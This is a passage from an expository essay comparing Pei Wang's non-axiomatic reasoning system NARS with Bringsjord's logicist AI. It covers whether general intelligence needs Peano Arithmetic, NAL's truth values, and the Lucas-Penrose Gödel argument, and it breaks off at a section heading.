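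Stone also objects to the search for a single definition. Wang sees AI as separate research fields that share a name mainly for historical reasons, whereas Stone thinks the field benefits from the variety. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has defined only intelligence, not AI. This objection matters less for the dispute with the logicists, which is about intelligence.

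Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with scarcity is a mark of intelligence, but want task success to play a larger role. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might exclude. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it almost never faces scarcity. Bees come close when they navigate, because they use landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on overcast days and a running record of their own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does one difficult thing superbly and copes badly with everything else, such as a composer of brilliant symphonies who cannot reliably find food or clothing.

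Neither example is decisive. If evolution gave bees their methods, Wang would call those methods instinct, and an expert that acquired its knowledge by learning must have coped with ignorance while learning. The composer has no procedure for writing a great symphony, so he or she works with insufficient knowledge, though only in one field. But Crosby and Shevlin have found a real gap. If adaptation only requires trying, a system that always adjusts sensibly but never gets better at anything would still be intelligent.

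Wang responded to the commentaries in the same journal. His later report, *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses the question of success by separating skill from intelligence. Wang defines skill, S(t), as how well a system solves problems at time t, and identifies intelligence more closely with S′(t), the rate at which skill grows. An ordinary program has a constant S, so its S′ is zero however well it performs. In machine learning, as he describes it, S rises during training and then levels off. In an adaptive system such as NARS, S should keep rising at a roughly steady rate.

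On this view, a program that scores 90 on a test every day is more skilled but less intelligent than one that climbs from 10 to 60 in a month. The distinction is reasonable, but accepting it means granting much of what Crosby and Shevlin wanted. Measuring a rate of improvement requires counting successes, so results still matter, even if the measure is the gain rather than the total.

### A logic built for mathematics

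Wang's case against the logicists begins with the history of logic. In *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, Wang (2021) writes that Aristotle, Leibniz and George Boole treated logic as the study of valid reasoning in general. Frege, Whitehead and Russell then rebuilt it as a foundation for mathematics, and theorem proving became the standard example of reasoning. Mathematics offers unusually favorable conditions for reasoning. In *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, Wang (2025) describes a subject where axioms sum up what is known, the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, and the resources a proof requires do not matter as long as they are finite. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang summarizes one of his 2004 papers as "The logic of mathematics is not the logic of cognition."

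The argument rests mainly on the difficulties that arise when logic is used outside mathematics. *Reasoning System and Logic*, a set of Wang's lecture notes, lists uncertainty, openness to new information, conclusions that go beyond the premises, evidence, relevance and the cost of search. Logic's origin in mathematics proves little by itself, since tools often work well outside the field that produced them, as number theory does in cryptography.

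Logicians have responses to all of these, such as non-monotonic logic for Tweety the penguin and probability theory for uncertainty. Wang objects that the responses are piecemeal. Each relaxes some assumptions of classical logic and keeps the others, so they rely on conflicting ideas of valid inference, and nobody can simply combine them into one general-purpose reasoner. He traces all the difficulties to insufficient knowledge and resources, and thinks it may be easier to handle them together in a new logic.

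*Types of inference systems*, part of Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, classifies reasoning systems by how much sufficiency they assume:

- A pure-axiomatic system has true axioms, rules that preserve truth, enough memory for any finite proof, and an algorithm that decides every statement in finite time.
- A semi-axiomatic system gives up some of these assumptions and keeps the rest.
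- A non-axiomatic system gives them all up.

Strictly defined, the term "pure-axiomatic" applies to very few systems. Presburger arithmetic qualifies, but Peano arithmetic does not, because no algorithm decides every sentence in its language. The remaining dispute is therefore between semi-axiomatic and non-axiomatic systems.

By this test, Bringsjord's calculi are semi-axiomatic. DCEC contains first-order logic, which is undecidable, and ShadowProver has to stop at a time limit. The inductive calculus, IDCEC, departs further from the classical model because it grades beliefs and lets an agent revise them. But it still has deductive rules that guarantee their conclusions if the premises are true, and an agent using it can hold the axioms of PA as premises that no experience could overturn. A logicist might well accept the label and defend the mixture. "That cube looks blue" and "every number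 has a successor" are very different claims, and it isn't obvious that a reasoner should hold both open to revision.

### Meaning and truth from experience

Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) belongs to the tradition of Aristotle's syllogisms. Its basic sentence is the inheritance statement S → P, which joins two terms and means that S is a kind of P, as in robin → bird. In propositional logic, by contrast, the arrow joins whole sentences and means "if … then".

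*Syntax and Semantics*, another set of Wang's lecture notes, starts from an idealised version called Inheritance Logic, in which knowledge is sufficient and every statement is either true or false. Every term is a kind of itself, and inheritance is transitive. Suppose that a system's entire experience consists of two statements:

- robin → bird
- bird → animal

Transitivity adds robin → animal. These three statements are true, and so are trivial ones such as bird → bird. Inheritance Logic treats everything else, including robin → singer, as false because it does not follow from experience.

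Terms get their meaning from experience as well. Leaving aside the term itself, the extension of "bird" consists of the known terms that fall under it, here only "robin", and its intension consists of those it falls under, here only "animal". Together they make up the whole meaning of "bird" for this system, so the meaning changes if the system learns that penguin → bird. In the usual semantics of first-order logic, by contrast, someone outside the system describes the relevant part of the world, "bird" refers to the birds in that description, and a statement is true if it matches the description. Wang objects that an adaptive system can rely only on its experience.

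By these definitions, S → P is true exactly when everything in the extension of S is also in the extension of P. One inheritance statement thus summarizes many smaller ones, each of which can serve as evidence for it. NAL uses this to reason with insufficient knowledge. For the statement swan → white thing, each swan the system encounters is positive evidence if it is white and negative evidence if it isn't. Terms in the intensions also provide evidence.

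Things that are not swans provide no such evidence, which removes a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised. In first-order logic, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white shoe is a non-black non-raven, so it seems to confirm that all ravens are black. In NAL these statements have different evidence. A black raven supports only the claim about ravens, a white shoe supports only the claim about non-black things, and a white raven counts against both. The drawback is that contraposition, which the Logic Theorist had proved as a theorem, is weaker in NAL, because positive evidence for a statement no longer supports its contrapositive.

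Wang applies the same idea to psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only E and 7 could reveal a violation, but people often choose E and 4. Wang argues that this is not a fallacy if positive evidence matters, because the 4 could support the rule by having a vowel on its back. That explains why people turn over the 4 but not why they don't turn over the 7, which might supply negative evidence.

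### Frequency and confidence

Every belief in NAL has a truth value made up of two numbers. Let w⁺ be the amount of positive evidence for a statement and w the total amount, positive and negative. Frequency, f, and confidence, c, are then:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence compares the evidence so far with the amount the system will have after receiving k more pieces, where k is a positive constant that the designers choose. With k = 1, the belief that swans are white might develop like this:

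| Swans seen | w⁺ | w | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 white | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 white, 1 black | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 75 white, 25 black | 75 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The first black swan lowers the frequency but raises the confidence, because the system now has more evidence. Confidence therefore measures how stable the frequency is, not the probability that the statement is true. After three white swans and a black one, the next swan will move the frequency either up to 4/5 or down to 3/5. These values differ by 0.2, which is 1 − c. After a hundred swans, the difference is only about 0.01. With a larger k, the system needs more evidence to reach the same confidence. With k = 10, three white swans give a confidence of 3/13, or about 0.23.

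The formula also gives "non-axiomatic" an exact meaning. An axiom would need a confidence of exactly 1. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, but no finite amount of experience can bring it there.

A statement such as swan → white thing is weaker than the first-order sentence ∀x (Swan(x) → White(x)), which a single black swan refutes however many white ones have been seen. Karl Popper's philosophy of science relies on this asymmetry between refuting a theory and confirming it. Wang replies that the asymmetry depends on treating a theory as a universal sentence. He has a point about swans, since people can sensibly keep saying that swans are white after they hear of a few black ones. In mathematics, though, one counterexample refutes a universal claim, and no one would accept a conjecture about even numbers as a theorem just because it had a frequency of 0.999.

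### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce noticed that swapping the conclusion of a deduction with one of its premises turns it into an induction or an abduction. NAL uses his patterns. In the table, M is the term that the premises share.

| Inference | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | From S → M and M → P, infer S → P | Robins are birds and birds are animals, so robins are animals. |
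| Induction | From M → S and M → P, infer S → P | Robins are birds and robins are animals, so birds are animals. |
| Abduction | From S → M and P → M, infer S → P | Robins are animals and birds are animals, so robins are birds. |

Induction and abduction can easily lead to false conclusions. From the premises that bats fly and birds fly, for example, abduction can conclude that bats are birds. NAL permits this inference but gives the conclusion low confidence. The premises amount to at most one piece of evidence, so with k = 1 the confidence cannot exceed 0.5, and later evidence can overturn the conclusion. For Wang, a rule is valid if the truth value it assigns to a conclusion properly measures the support from the premises, so weak inferences can be as valid as strong ones.

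Induction also works in both directions. The example in the table supports animal → bird just as much as bird → animal, because robins are both birds and animals. Further experience distinguishes the two statements. A dog, for example, is negative evidence for animal → bird but has no bearing on bird → animal.

This treatment helps with a problem that Bringsjord's group encountered in its own work on abduction, where the same template could lead to both the conclusion that an object has a property and the conclusion that it doesn't. In NAL, such conclusions count as positive and negative evidence about the same statement. If they come from separate experiences, a revision rule combines them.

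All three patterns need a shared term, so NARS can infer nothing from robin → bird and oak → tree. Classical propositional logic, by contrast, counts "if p then q" as true whenever p is false or q is true, so it accepts "if the moon is cheese, robins are birds". Wang's lecture notes *Statement as Term* instead define implication by derivation, which requires the two statements to be related in content. This blocks some classical theorems, including p → (q → p), by which a true statement follows from anything, and (p ∧ ¬p) → q, by which anything follows from a contradiction. Theorems whose parts are suitably connected still hold, such as the one that derives p → r from p → q and q → r.

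A reasoner that receives conflicting reports needs some way to keep a contradiction from affecting unrelated beliefs. When Alice perceives a blue cube and Bob perceives an orange sphere in the same place, DCEC can derive every formula. NARS would have uncertain beliefs about the object, but its beliefs about robins would not change.

### Are the axioms hiding in the rules?

NARS cannot revise the grammar of its language, its inference rules, its truth-value formulas or the constant k, because its designers fix them. They also rely on Inheritance Logic, which has its own theorems, such as that things that are both red and round are red. A sceptic could therefore argue that Wang has only moved the axioms into the rules, as a logician can do with PA's induction schema.

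In *Statement as Term*, Wang acknowledges that NAL's rules incorporate the theorems of Inheritance Logic, but denies that these theorems are among the system's beliefs. He confines statements that are true by definition to the meta level, where designers describe the system. He calls the system the "Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System" (NARS), "non-axiomatic" because new experience can challenge any of its beliefs and a "reasoning system" because it still follows a logic. Similarly, he holds that each small step follows a fixed algorithm, but how the steps combine to solve a problem depends on the system's experience.

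This is a good defence of the name, because a fixed rule and a fixed belief have different effects when evidence conflicts with a conclusion. Many people would agree that a car seat is a kind of seat and that seats are a kind of furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture. A system that held both premises as axioms, and treated inheritance as transitive, would have to accept that car seats are furniture. NARS would draw the same conclusion at first, but enough contrary evidence would outweigh it.

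The sceptic is still right that NARS cannot correct the assumption about categories that produces such failures. However many it encounters, its built-in rule for deduction will go on treating "is a kind of" as transitive, so it can correct only the conclusions. Wang could reply that any reasoner needs some fixed rules, since a system that revised all of them at once would have no way to judge the revision. That shows that some rules have to stay fixed, but not that they should be the ones built into NARS.

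NARS can, however, learn rules other than its own. According to *Statement as Term*, it can emulate any logic by representing that logic's sentences and truth values as terms and its inference rules as implication statements. NARS could learn PA this way, as a theory it can apply or set aside, with theorems that are certain only within the theory.

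## Does general intelligence need Peano Arithmetic?

A system that can apply PA or set it aside may be able to use the axioms without believing them. Someone who holds that general intelligence needs PA could therefore mean any of four things:

- A generally intelligent system must be able to calculate with numbers.
- It must be able to learn PA and use it.
- It must be certain that PA's axioms are true.
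- All its reasoning must rest on PA.

These claims are largely independent. A shopkeeper who has never heard of an axiom can calculate, and a mathematician can prove theorems in PA while doubting that it is consistent. In 2011 one such doubter, Edward Nelson of Princeton University, announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, then withdrew it within days after Terence Tao and others pointed out a mistake.

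### A test that NARS passes

Bringsjord's group has measured NARS against Peano Arithmetic directly. *The M Cognitive Meta-architecture as Touchstone for Standard Modeling of AGI-Level Minds* (Bringsjord, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test of whether a design for a mind meets a minimum standard for human-level general intelligence. Patrick Hammer, a NARS developer, co-edited the proceedings of the 2023 artificial general intelligence conference, where the paper appeared. The paper starts with arithmetic because Bringsjord and colleagues consider mathematics the only "non-negotiable" ground for telling general intelligence from ordinary AI.

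The test begins with an English sentence such as "Gödel believes that 2 + 2 = 4". In the group's own formal framework, M, the corresponding formula applies a belief operator to SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0. A candidate design must also have a formula that is true exactly when the English sentence is. Someone must then prove that the candidate's formula holds exactly when M's does.

The researchers count a NARS agent as believing that 2 + 2 = 4 if it holds the statement with a frequency of 1. The agent can acquire this belief by receiving it as input, as a relation called "add" between 2, 2 and 4. The researchers sketch a proof that a NARS agent has the belief if and only if an M agent with ideal perception would. If the NARS agent has the belief, it received either the statement itself or others that imply it. The M agent would have perceived the same statements, so it would believe them and draw the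 same conclusion. The argument in the other direction is similar. The researchers conclude that NARS meets the standard, and leave the full proofs for later work.

So the logicists found in favour of NARS when they judged it by PA, but the test is very easy to pass. Nothing in the sketch depends on arithmetic, and the same argument would work for "swans are white". Robinson arithmetic (Q), which has no induction, proves 2 + 2 = 4, and the researchers themselves note that it also holds in Presburger arithmetic.

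The test also ignores confidence, on the grounds that confidence affects only how likely NARS is to revise a belief. That is what Wang and the logicists disagree about. With k = 1, a single report that 2 + 2 = 4 gives the statement a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, which is enough for the agent to pass.

A language model would fail the test no matter how much mathematics it could produce. The researchers imagine one, Larry, that can state any theorem of number theory, such as that every cube n³ is the sum of n consecutive odd numbers (27 = 7 + 9 + 11). Larry fails because it has no internal formulas to compare with M's. A NARS agent that had learned a single sum would pass, so the result depends on how a system stores its beliefs and very little on how much arithmetic it knows.

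Such contact between the two groups seems to be rare. No title from 2017 to 2022 on the RAIR Lab (2022) publication list mentions NARS. The 2024 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues on graded, revisable belief does not cite Wang, who has worked on that subject for decades. A reader has to compare what each side has written separately to find out what they disagree about.

### Which claims each side accepts

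| Claim about a generally intelligent system | Bringsjord's group | Wang's group |
|---|---|---|
| It must be able to calculate. | Yes | Calculation is useful, but following a fixed procedure is not intelligence. |
| It must be able to learn and use PA. | Yes | Yes, because it must be open to any task. |
| It must be certain of PA's axioms. | Mathematical beliefs can be certain, and only they can. | No belief can be certain. |
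| All its reasoning must rest on PA. | No | No |

Bringsjord's group assumes that a general AI has a command of elementary arithmetic. In *NARS an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Project*, Isaev and Hammer list instinct, exhaustive search and numerical calculation by an algorithm among the things that are not intelligence. These views are compatible, since an intelligent system may need abilities that are not themselves signs of intelligence. But under Wang's definition, an animal that adapts well would be intelligent even if it could not count.

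Wang and Bringsjord's group disagree less about learning PA than one might expect. Wang's definition excludes a system that could never learn PA, but it does not require a system to know PA already. Bringsjord's group wants more, and its full test would cover every statement provable from the axioms that ordinary mathematics requires.

The main disagreement is about certainty. The group's inductive calculus, IDCEC, reserves its highest level of belief, "certain", for mathematical propositions and puts what an agent perceives one level lower, at "evident". In NARS, beliefs about numbers are as open to revision as empirical beliefs.

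It is less clear how an IDCEC agent could *become* certain of PA. Under the rules in the 2024 paper, an agent that reads the axioms in a book perceives only that the book contains them. If someone tells the agent that the axioms are true, it believes them at the level "more likely than not". A conclusion is only as strong as its weakest premise, so reasoning from that testimony cannot raise the level. Unless another rule of the calculus supplies the certainty, the designers have to build it in. This is reasonable for a theory as well tested as PA, but the agent's certainty then rests on its designers' judgement.

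Neither side claims that all reasoning depends on PA. ShadowProver proved that Rover is scary without using arithmetic. Bringsjord, Oswald and colleagues expect attention and perception to be the hardest parts of a mind to cover with their test.

### Instances and proofs

A proof in PA can give certainty about every number at once. For example, PA proves "0 + x = x for every x" with one use of induction.

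NARS could approach the same sentence by checking cases. Each number that stays the same when added to zero is a piece of positive evidence. After 99 cases, with k = 1, the belief has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 99/100, or 0.99. After 999 cases the confidence is 0.999, and it never reaches 1 however many cases are checked.

The two methods differ by more than the missing 0.01. Q proves every one of these cases but not the general sentence, so accumulating cases is not enough even in a formal system. PA's proof also shows that whenever the equation holds for one number, it holds for the next.

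NARS could learn that link too but would have trouble using it. When both premises of a deduction have a frequency of 1, NAL sets the conclusion's confidence to the product of their confidences. If the link has a confidence of 0.99, a chain of a hundred steps keeps at most about 37% of its initial confidence, so NARS would do better to check the hundredth number directly.

For 0 + x = x, the cases at least point to the right answer, but cases do not always do so. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n greater than 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, exactly half have an odd number (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8).

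In 1958 Colin Haselgrove proved that the conjecture is false, without finding a number at which it fails. Minoru Tanaka identified the first such number, 906,150,257, in 1980. A NARS agent that had checked every number below it, starting from 2, would have had 906,150,255 positive cases, no negative ones, and a confidence of about 0.999999999.

The counterexample would prove the conjecture false but lower the belief's frequency only from 1 to about 0.999999999. The conjecture also fails at most of the next 300,000 or so numbers, but even if it failed at all of them, the frequency would stay above 0.999.

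In one sense NARS's judgment is correct, because its frequency and confidence both describe the evidence accurately. But a mathematician wants to know whether there are any exceptions, and neither value settles that. Haselgrove's proof established that exceptions exist, more than twenty years before anyone identified the smallest one.

Mathematicians rely on cases when they decide what to try to prove. Pólya later wrote a two-volume work about this, *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*. NAL is a plausible model of that stage of mathematics, but it would be a poor substitute for proof.

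### Using PA without believing it

Wang can make a general argument instead of relying on cases. If NARS adopted PA as a theory, it would have two separate beliefs. The first, that PA proves 0 + x = x, is about what follows from PA's axioms. The second, that PA is a reliable guide to counting things such as apples, is about the world. New evidence could change either belief without changing the other.

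People already treat geometry this way. Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms whatever the shape of physical space, and physicists now use a different geometry to describe gravity. Arithmetic allows the same distinction between what follows from the axioms and what describes the world, though few people think of it as equally replaceable.

The drawback is that long proofs would lose confidence like the chain of a hundred steps. That loss is reasonable if it represents the risk of error, since a person also trusts a long calculation less than a short one. But a proof checker rarely makes errors, so NARS would do better to run one and treat its result as a single observation. The design allows this, since according to Temple University's *NARS as an AGI*, Narsese, the language of NARS, can serve as a programming language if the system has suitable basic operations, and NARS can learn to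 program in other languages through it.

A logicist could correctly object that the checker, a logicist machine, would then be doing the mathematics. This does not count against Wang, because NARS could still select which theorems to look for and how much weight to give the result, just as a person can use a calculator without reasoning the way it works.

The claim that NARS can learn and use PA is still a prediction. *Scope and Boundary*, a set of Temple University course notes, lists mathematics, natural language and self-control among the upper layers of NAL that the team has yet to implement.

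The logicists have an early advantage here because SNARK, the first-order prover inside ShadowProver, can work from PA's axioms once they are entered. But the induction schema stands for infinitely many axioms, so a person or program must also choose which instances to supply, and finding the right one is often the hard part of a proof. Neural networks, which belong to neither programme, can now write proofs that a machine checks.

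### Does a general AI contain PA?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a general AI "contains Peano Arithmetic". Gumbau Mezquita reasons that narrow AI can work within decidable theories, such as that of the real numbers, but a general AI must be able to express every computable function and therefore needs whole numbers with addition and multiplication. This claim is part of an argument that nobody can build a general method for certifying that general AI systems are safe.

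The conclusion does not follow, because Robinson's Q can already represent every computable function. For each such function f, there is a formula φ(x, y) with the following property. Whenever f(n) = m, Q proves

∀y (φ(n, y) ↔ y = m)

with numerals in place of n and m. In other words, Q can prove what the function's value is for any particular input. Q has no induction, so a system can express all computable functions without containing PA.

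A system can also *compute* every such function without any axioms. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Given an unlimited grid and the right starting pattern, the game can carry out any computation. It has no sentences, so it cannot believe or prove anything about numbers.

Gumbau Mezquita also uses "PA" in an unusual way, defining it as the natural numbers together with their operations and later writing that first-order logic is too weak to contain it. In the standard sense, PA is a first-order theory. The natural numbers are one model of that theory, and it has other models that also include infinitely large elements. A machine can manipulate numbers without having any particular theory of them.

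PA may still matter to the people who verify the machine. To prove that a program never does something dangerous, however long it runs, they would normally show that it starts in a safe state and that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state. This is a proof by induction, so a verifier has good reason to use PA or something like it. But using PA at the meta level implies nothing about what the system itself believes. Much of the paper's case against certification relies on Rice's theorem rather than on PA. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

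*AI Misconceptions*, a paper from Wang's pages at Temple University, questions the similar assumption that Gödel's theorem applies to all AI systems. The theorem applies to axiomatic systems that can express arithmetic. Running on a computer that does arithmetic does not by itself make an AI system one of these.

### Why stop at PA?

If a general intelligence did have to be certain of some theory of arithmetic, that theory should not obviously be PA. Much everyday arithmetic can be done in a weaker theory. A shopper who compares the cost of three apples with that of five pears only has to add, compare and multiply by fixed numbers. Presburger arithmetic covers all of these operations, but it cannot express the general rule that n apples at p pence each cost n × p pence, because that rule multiplies two variables.

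Some mathematics, such as Goodstein's theorem, needs more than PA. The theorem is about sequences that anyone can calculate. We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. We then change every 2 to a 3, subtract 1, and write the result in powers of 3. Next we change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for an extraordinarily long time.

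Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches zero. For the one that starts from 4, the number of steps has more than 121 million digits. A machine that judged by the cases it could check would conclude that this sequence grows forever, so those cases are even more misleading than the ones for Pólya's conjecture.

PA can prove, for each particular starting number, that the Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which says this holds for every starting number. Similarly, Q can prove each instance of 0 + x = x but not the general statement. The usual proof of Goodstein's theorem pairs each term of the sequence with an ordinal (ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers). These ordinals get smaller at every step, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end.

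Mathematicians accept that proof, so PA does not include everything they are sure of about whole numbers. The full test proposed by Bringsjord's group also goes beyond PA. It draws on reverse mathematics, a field that works out which axioms each theorem requires, and some of those axioms are stronger than PA's.

There are two good arguments for stopping at PA anyway. Solomon Feferman argued that science needs nothing stronger. He developed a system called W that can define real numbers and functions and carry out most or all of the mathematics scientists use. W has a much richer language than PA, but PA already proves every sentence of arithmetic that W proves. The philosopher Daniel Isaacson argued that PA captures exactly what people can learn by understanding the natural numbers alone, and that truths it can't prove depend on further ideas. Goodstein's theorem is a good example, since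 its proof relies on infinite ordinals.

Feferman's argument concerns what scientists need to prove, and Isaacson's concerns what the idea of a natural number contains. Both give mathematicians a reason to single out PA, but neither implies that a mind without PA would lack general intelligence.

### Numbers before axioms

Keren (2021), in *The Role of General Intelligence in Mathematical Reasoning*, points out that people understand numbers first and only later recognise axioms such as PA's as true, so they do not learn about numbers from axioms. Infants and many animals can judge quantities roughly. Adults seem to use a similar sense of size even with written numbers. This would explain why they find it harder to tell that 69 is less than 71 than that 61 is less than 69, even though the first digits alone are enough to compare 69 and 71.

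Keren quotes the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who argues that five-year-olds know which numbers are the genuine ones, whereas PA's axioms also fit models with extra elements. Dehaene concludes that "our brain does not rely on axioms". This is convincing as an account of how children learn to count. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the ability is innate, but neither side thinks that children start with axioms. Dehaene's conclusion is less convincing about advanced mathematics, because knowing which numbers are genuine does not enable most five-year-olds to say whether every Goodstein sequence reaches zero.

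Keren's main example concerns multiplication. A child might wonder why adding 3 four times gives the same result as adding 4 three times. The order of counting alone does not explain this, and the rule fails for infinite orderings. An endless line of pairs is still a single endless line, but two endless lines placed one after the other are not.

Thinking about quantity explains why four times three equals three times four. Four rows of three dots become three rows of four when someone turns the page sideways, and the number of dots stays the same. Drawing on work by the philosopher Mark Steiner, Keren argues that people switch between order and quantity without noticing, because the two always agree for finite numbers.

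PA proves the same law with several inductions. The dots are a different kind of evidence from that proof or a list of checked cases, because anyone who sees why turning the page works can see that it works for every pair of numbers. People can therefore be sure of some general truths about numbers without PA. A logicist could reply that pictures sometimes mislead and that a formal proof is easier to check. These are good reasons to give a machine access to PA, but not to make PA the source of everything it knows about numbers.

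Bringsjord, Oswald and colleagues would not see the psychology as a problem, because they say they have no particular interest in the human mind and want a standard for any general intelligence. But people are generally intelligent, and hardly any have heard of PA. Peano published his axioms in 1889, about two thousand years after Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes.

The logicists' best answer is that Euclid was already using induction, which is part of Peano Arithmetic. His proof needs the fact that every number above 1 has a prime divisor. He proved this from the principle that a sequence of positive whole numbers cannot decrease forever, which is induction in another form.

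## What Gödel's theorems imply for each approach

A machine that does all its arithmetic in Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove every truth about whole numbers, because Gödel's first theorem applies to it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas drew a much larger conclusion from Gödel's work, that no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended versions of the same argument.

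### The Lucas-Penrose argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite list of starting assumptions and kinds of operation. On paper, these become the axioms and rules of a formal system, and the statements the machine can produce as true are the system's theorems.
2. If the system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, G, that it cannot prove.
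3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so minds are not machines.

Lucas argues that giving the machine G as a new axiom does not answer his argument, because it produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically has one that it never proves. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first names a definite machine and he then looks for something it cannot do. He accepts that machines may be better than people at almost everything else, since one difference is enough for his conclusion.

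The standard objection is to step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true. A system that meets the conditions of the second theorem can prove that conditional too, but it cannot prove its own consistency. A person therefore has an advantage only if they know the system is consistent, and following Gödel's proof does not provide that knowledge.

Gentzen's proof gives people good reason to believe that PA is consistent. But a program that searches for proofs in ZFC can also prove that PA is consistent, and so prove PA's Gödel sentence. Rapaport (2022) makes the general point in *Will AI Succeed?* that a second computer could establish what the first could not. To surpass every machine, people would have to recognise that any system that might match their own minds is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument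 about Gödel’s Theorem*, Paul Benacerraf objected that such a system might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence.

Lucas had already heard the objection about consistency from Hartley Rogers and Hilary Putnam. He answered that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy, and that they have to assume their own consistency to think at all. But that assumption could still be false. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which fitted common sense and turned out to be inconsistent.

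Penrose's 1994 version assumes that a mathematician, Ruth, knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything Ruth can know. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which consists of F plus the assumption that F captures everything she can know. Ruth can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But under that assumption, she can know only what F′ proves, and F′ cannot prove that sentence. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no such F exists.

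The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim that Ruth knows her reasoning to be sound. Mathematicians do make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the error in it until 1890. Penrose replies that only the claims mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true have to be sound. Drew McDermott, who had criticised the logicists in 1987, found that term too vague.

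Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), examined Penrose's argument in a formal system that can express the notions of truth and provability it requires, and found the argument invalid there. The system proves Gödel's weaker claim from 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. However, the system can neither prove nor refute either half of that claim.

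### Wang's three misconceptions

Wang rejects step 1 instead. In *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he traces many arguments about the limits of AI to three assumptions:

- **An AI system is an axiomatic system.** Lucas and Penrose rely on this.
- **An AI system solves problems as a Turing machine does.** A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of states and an unlimited tape. Critics who think that a computer can never be original often assume that it needs a ready-made algorithm for each problem.
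- **An AI system's symbols get their meaning only from an outside interpretation, as in model-theoretic semantics.** John Searle relied on this when he argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them.

Wang accepts that many AI researchers have built systems that fit these assumptions, and that the critics are right about those systems.

His second point depends on what counts as the problem. Suppose a learning program answers a question badly on Monday and, after training, answers it well on Friday. It follows an algorithm for learning, but it has no fixed algorithm for answering that question, because its answer changed. Wang grants that the program's lifetime of input and output still corresponds to a Turing machine. He is arguing about the right level of description, so his point doesn't give NARS any power that other programs lack.

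On the first assumption, he contrasts axiomatic systems with "open" ones such as NARS, which take in new information and may contain contradictions.

### Does incompleteness apply to NARS?

Gödel's theorem requires a consistent system that contains at least Robinson's Q and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. The system's theorems include everything that follows from its axioms, however long the derivation. At any moment, NARS has a finite list of beliefs, which an algorithm can recognise, but these beliefs do not meet the other conditions. Even if a user gave NARS every axiom of Q, it would lack most of their consequences, because it derives only what it has time for. It may also have evidence both for and against the same sentence.

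The first half of Gödel's proof also assumes that a contradiction is fatal to the system, but NARS can tolerate contradictions. If NARS believed G and then found evidence for ¬G, it would adjust the belief and continue reasoning. Wang is right that the theorem does not apply to these beliefs.

Lucas had considered a similar design, suggested by Rogers, in which a machine provisionally accepts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that a machine must proceed either at random or by definite rules, and that Gödel's method works against any definite rules. This claim is too strong, because the method requires that some program can list the system's theorems, and a machine that withdraws statements may not provide such a list.

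For example, a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, provisionally accepting each one alongside the axioms of PA while searching for contradictions. When it finds one, it replaces the latest sentence involved with its negation and starts again on the sentences after that. If PA is consistent, the program switches between each sentence and its negation only finitely many times, and the sentences it settles on form a consistent and complete theory. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because no program can list exactly those sentences, and this one never indicates which of its choices are final.

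Lucas also objects, more convincingly, that a machine that revises its beliefs may settle on ¬G instead of G, since adding ¬G to a consistent system causes no contradiction. Its theory would then be consistent but wrong about the natural numbers. No program of this kind can settle on exactly the truths of arithmetic, so revising beliefs avoids Gödel's theorem but does not give access to every truth.

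Lucas also thought it irrational to accept a rule of inference in one case and reject it in another merely to avoid a contradiction. NARS avoids this by applying its rules the same way in every case and treating the conclusions as evidence.

### What the escape costs

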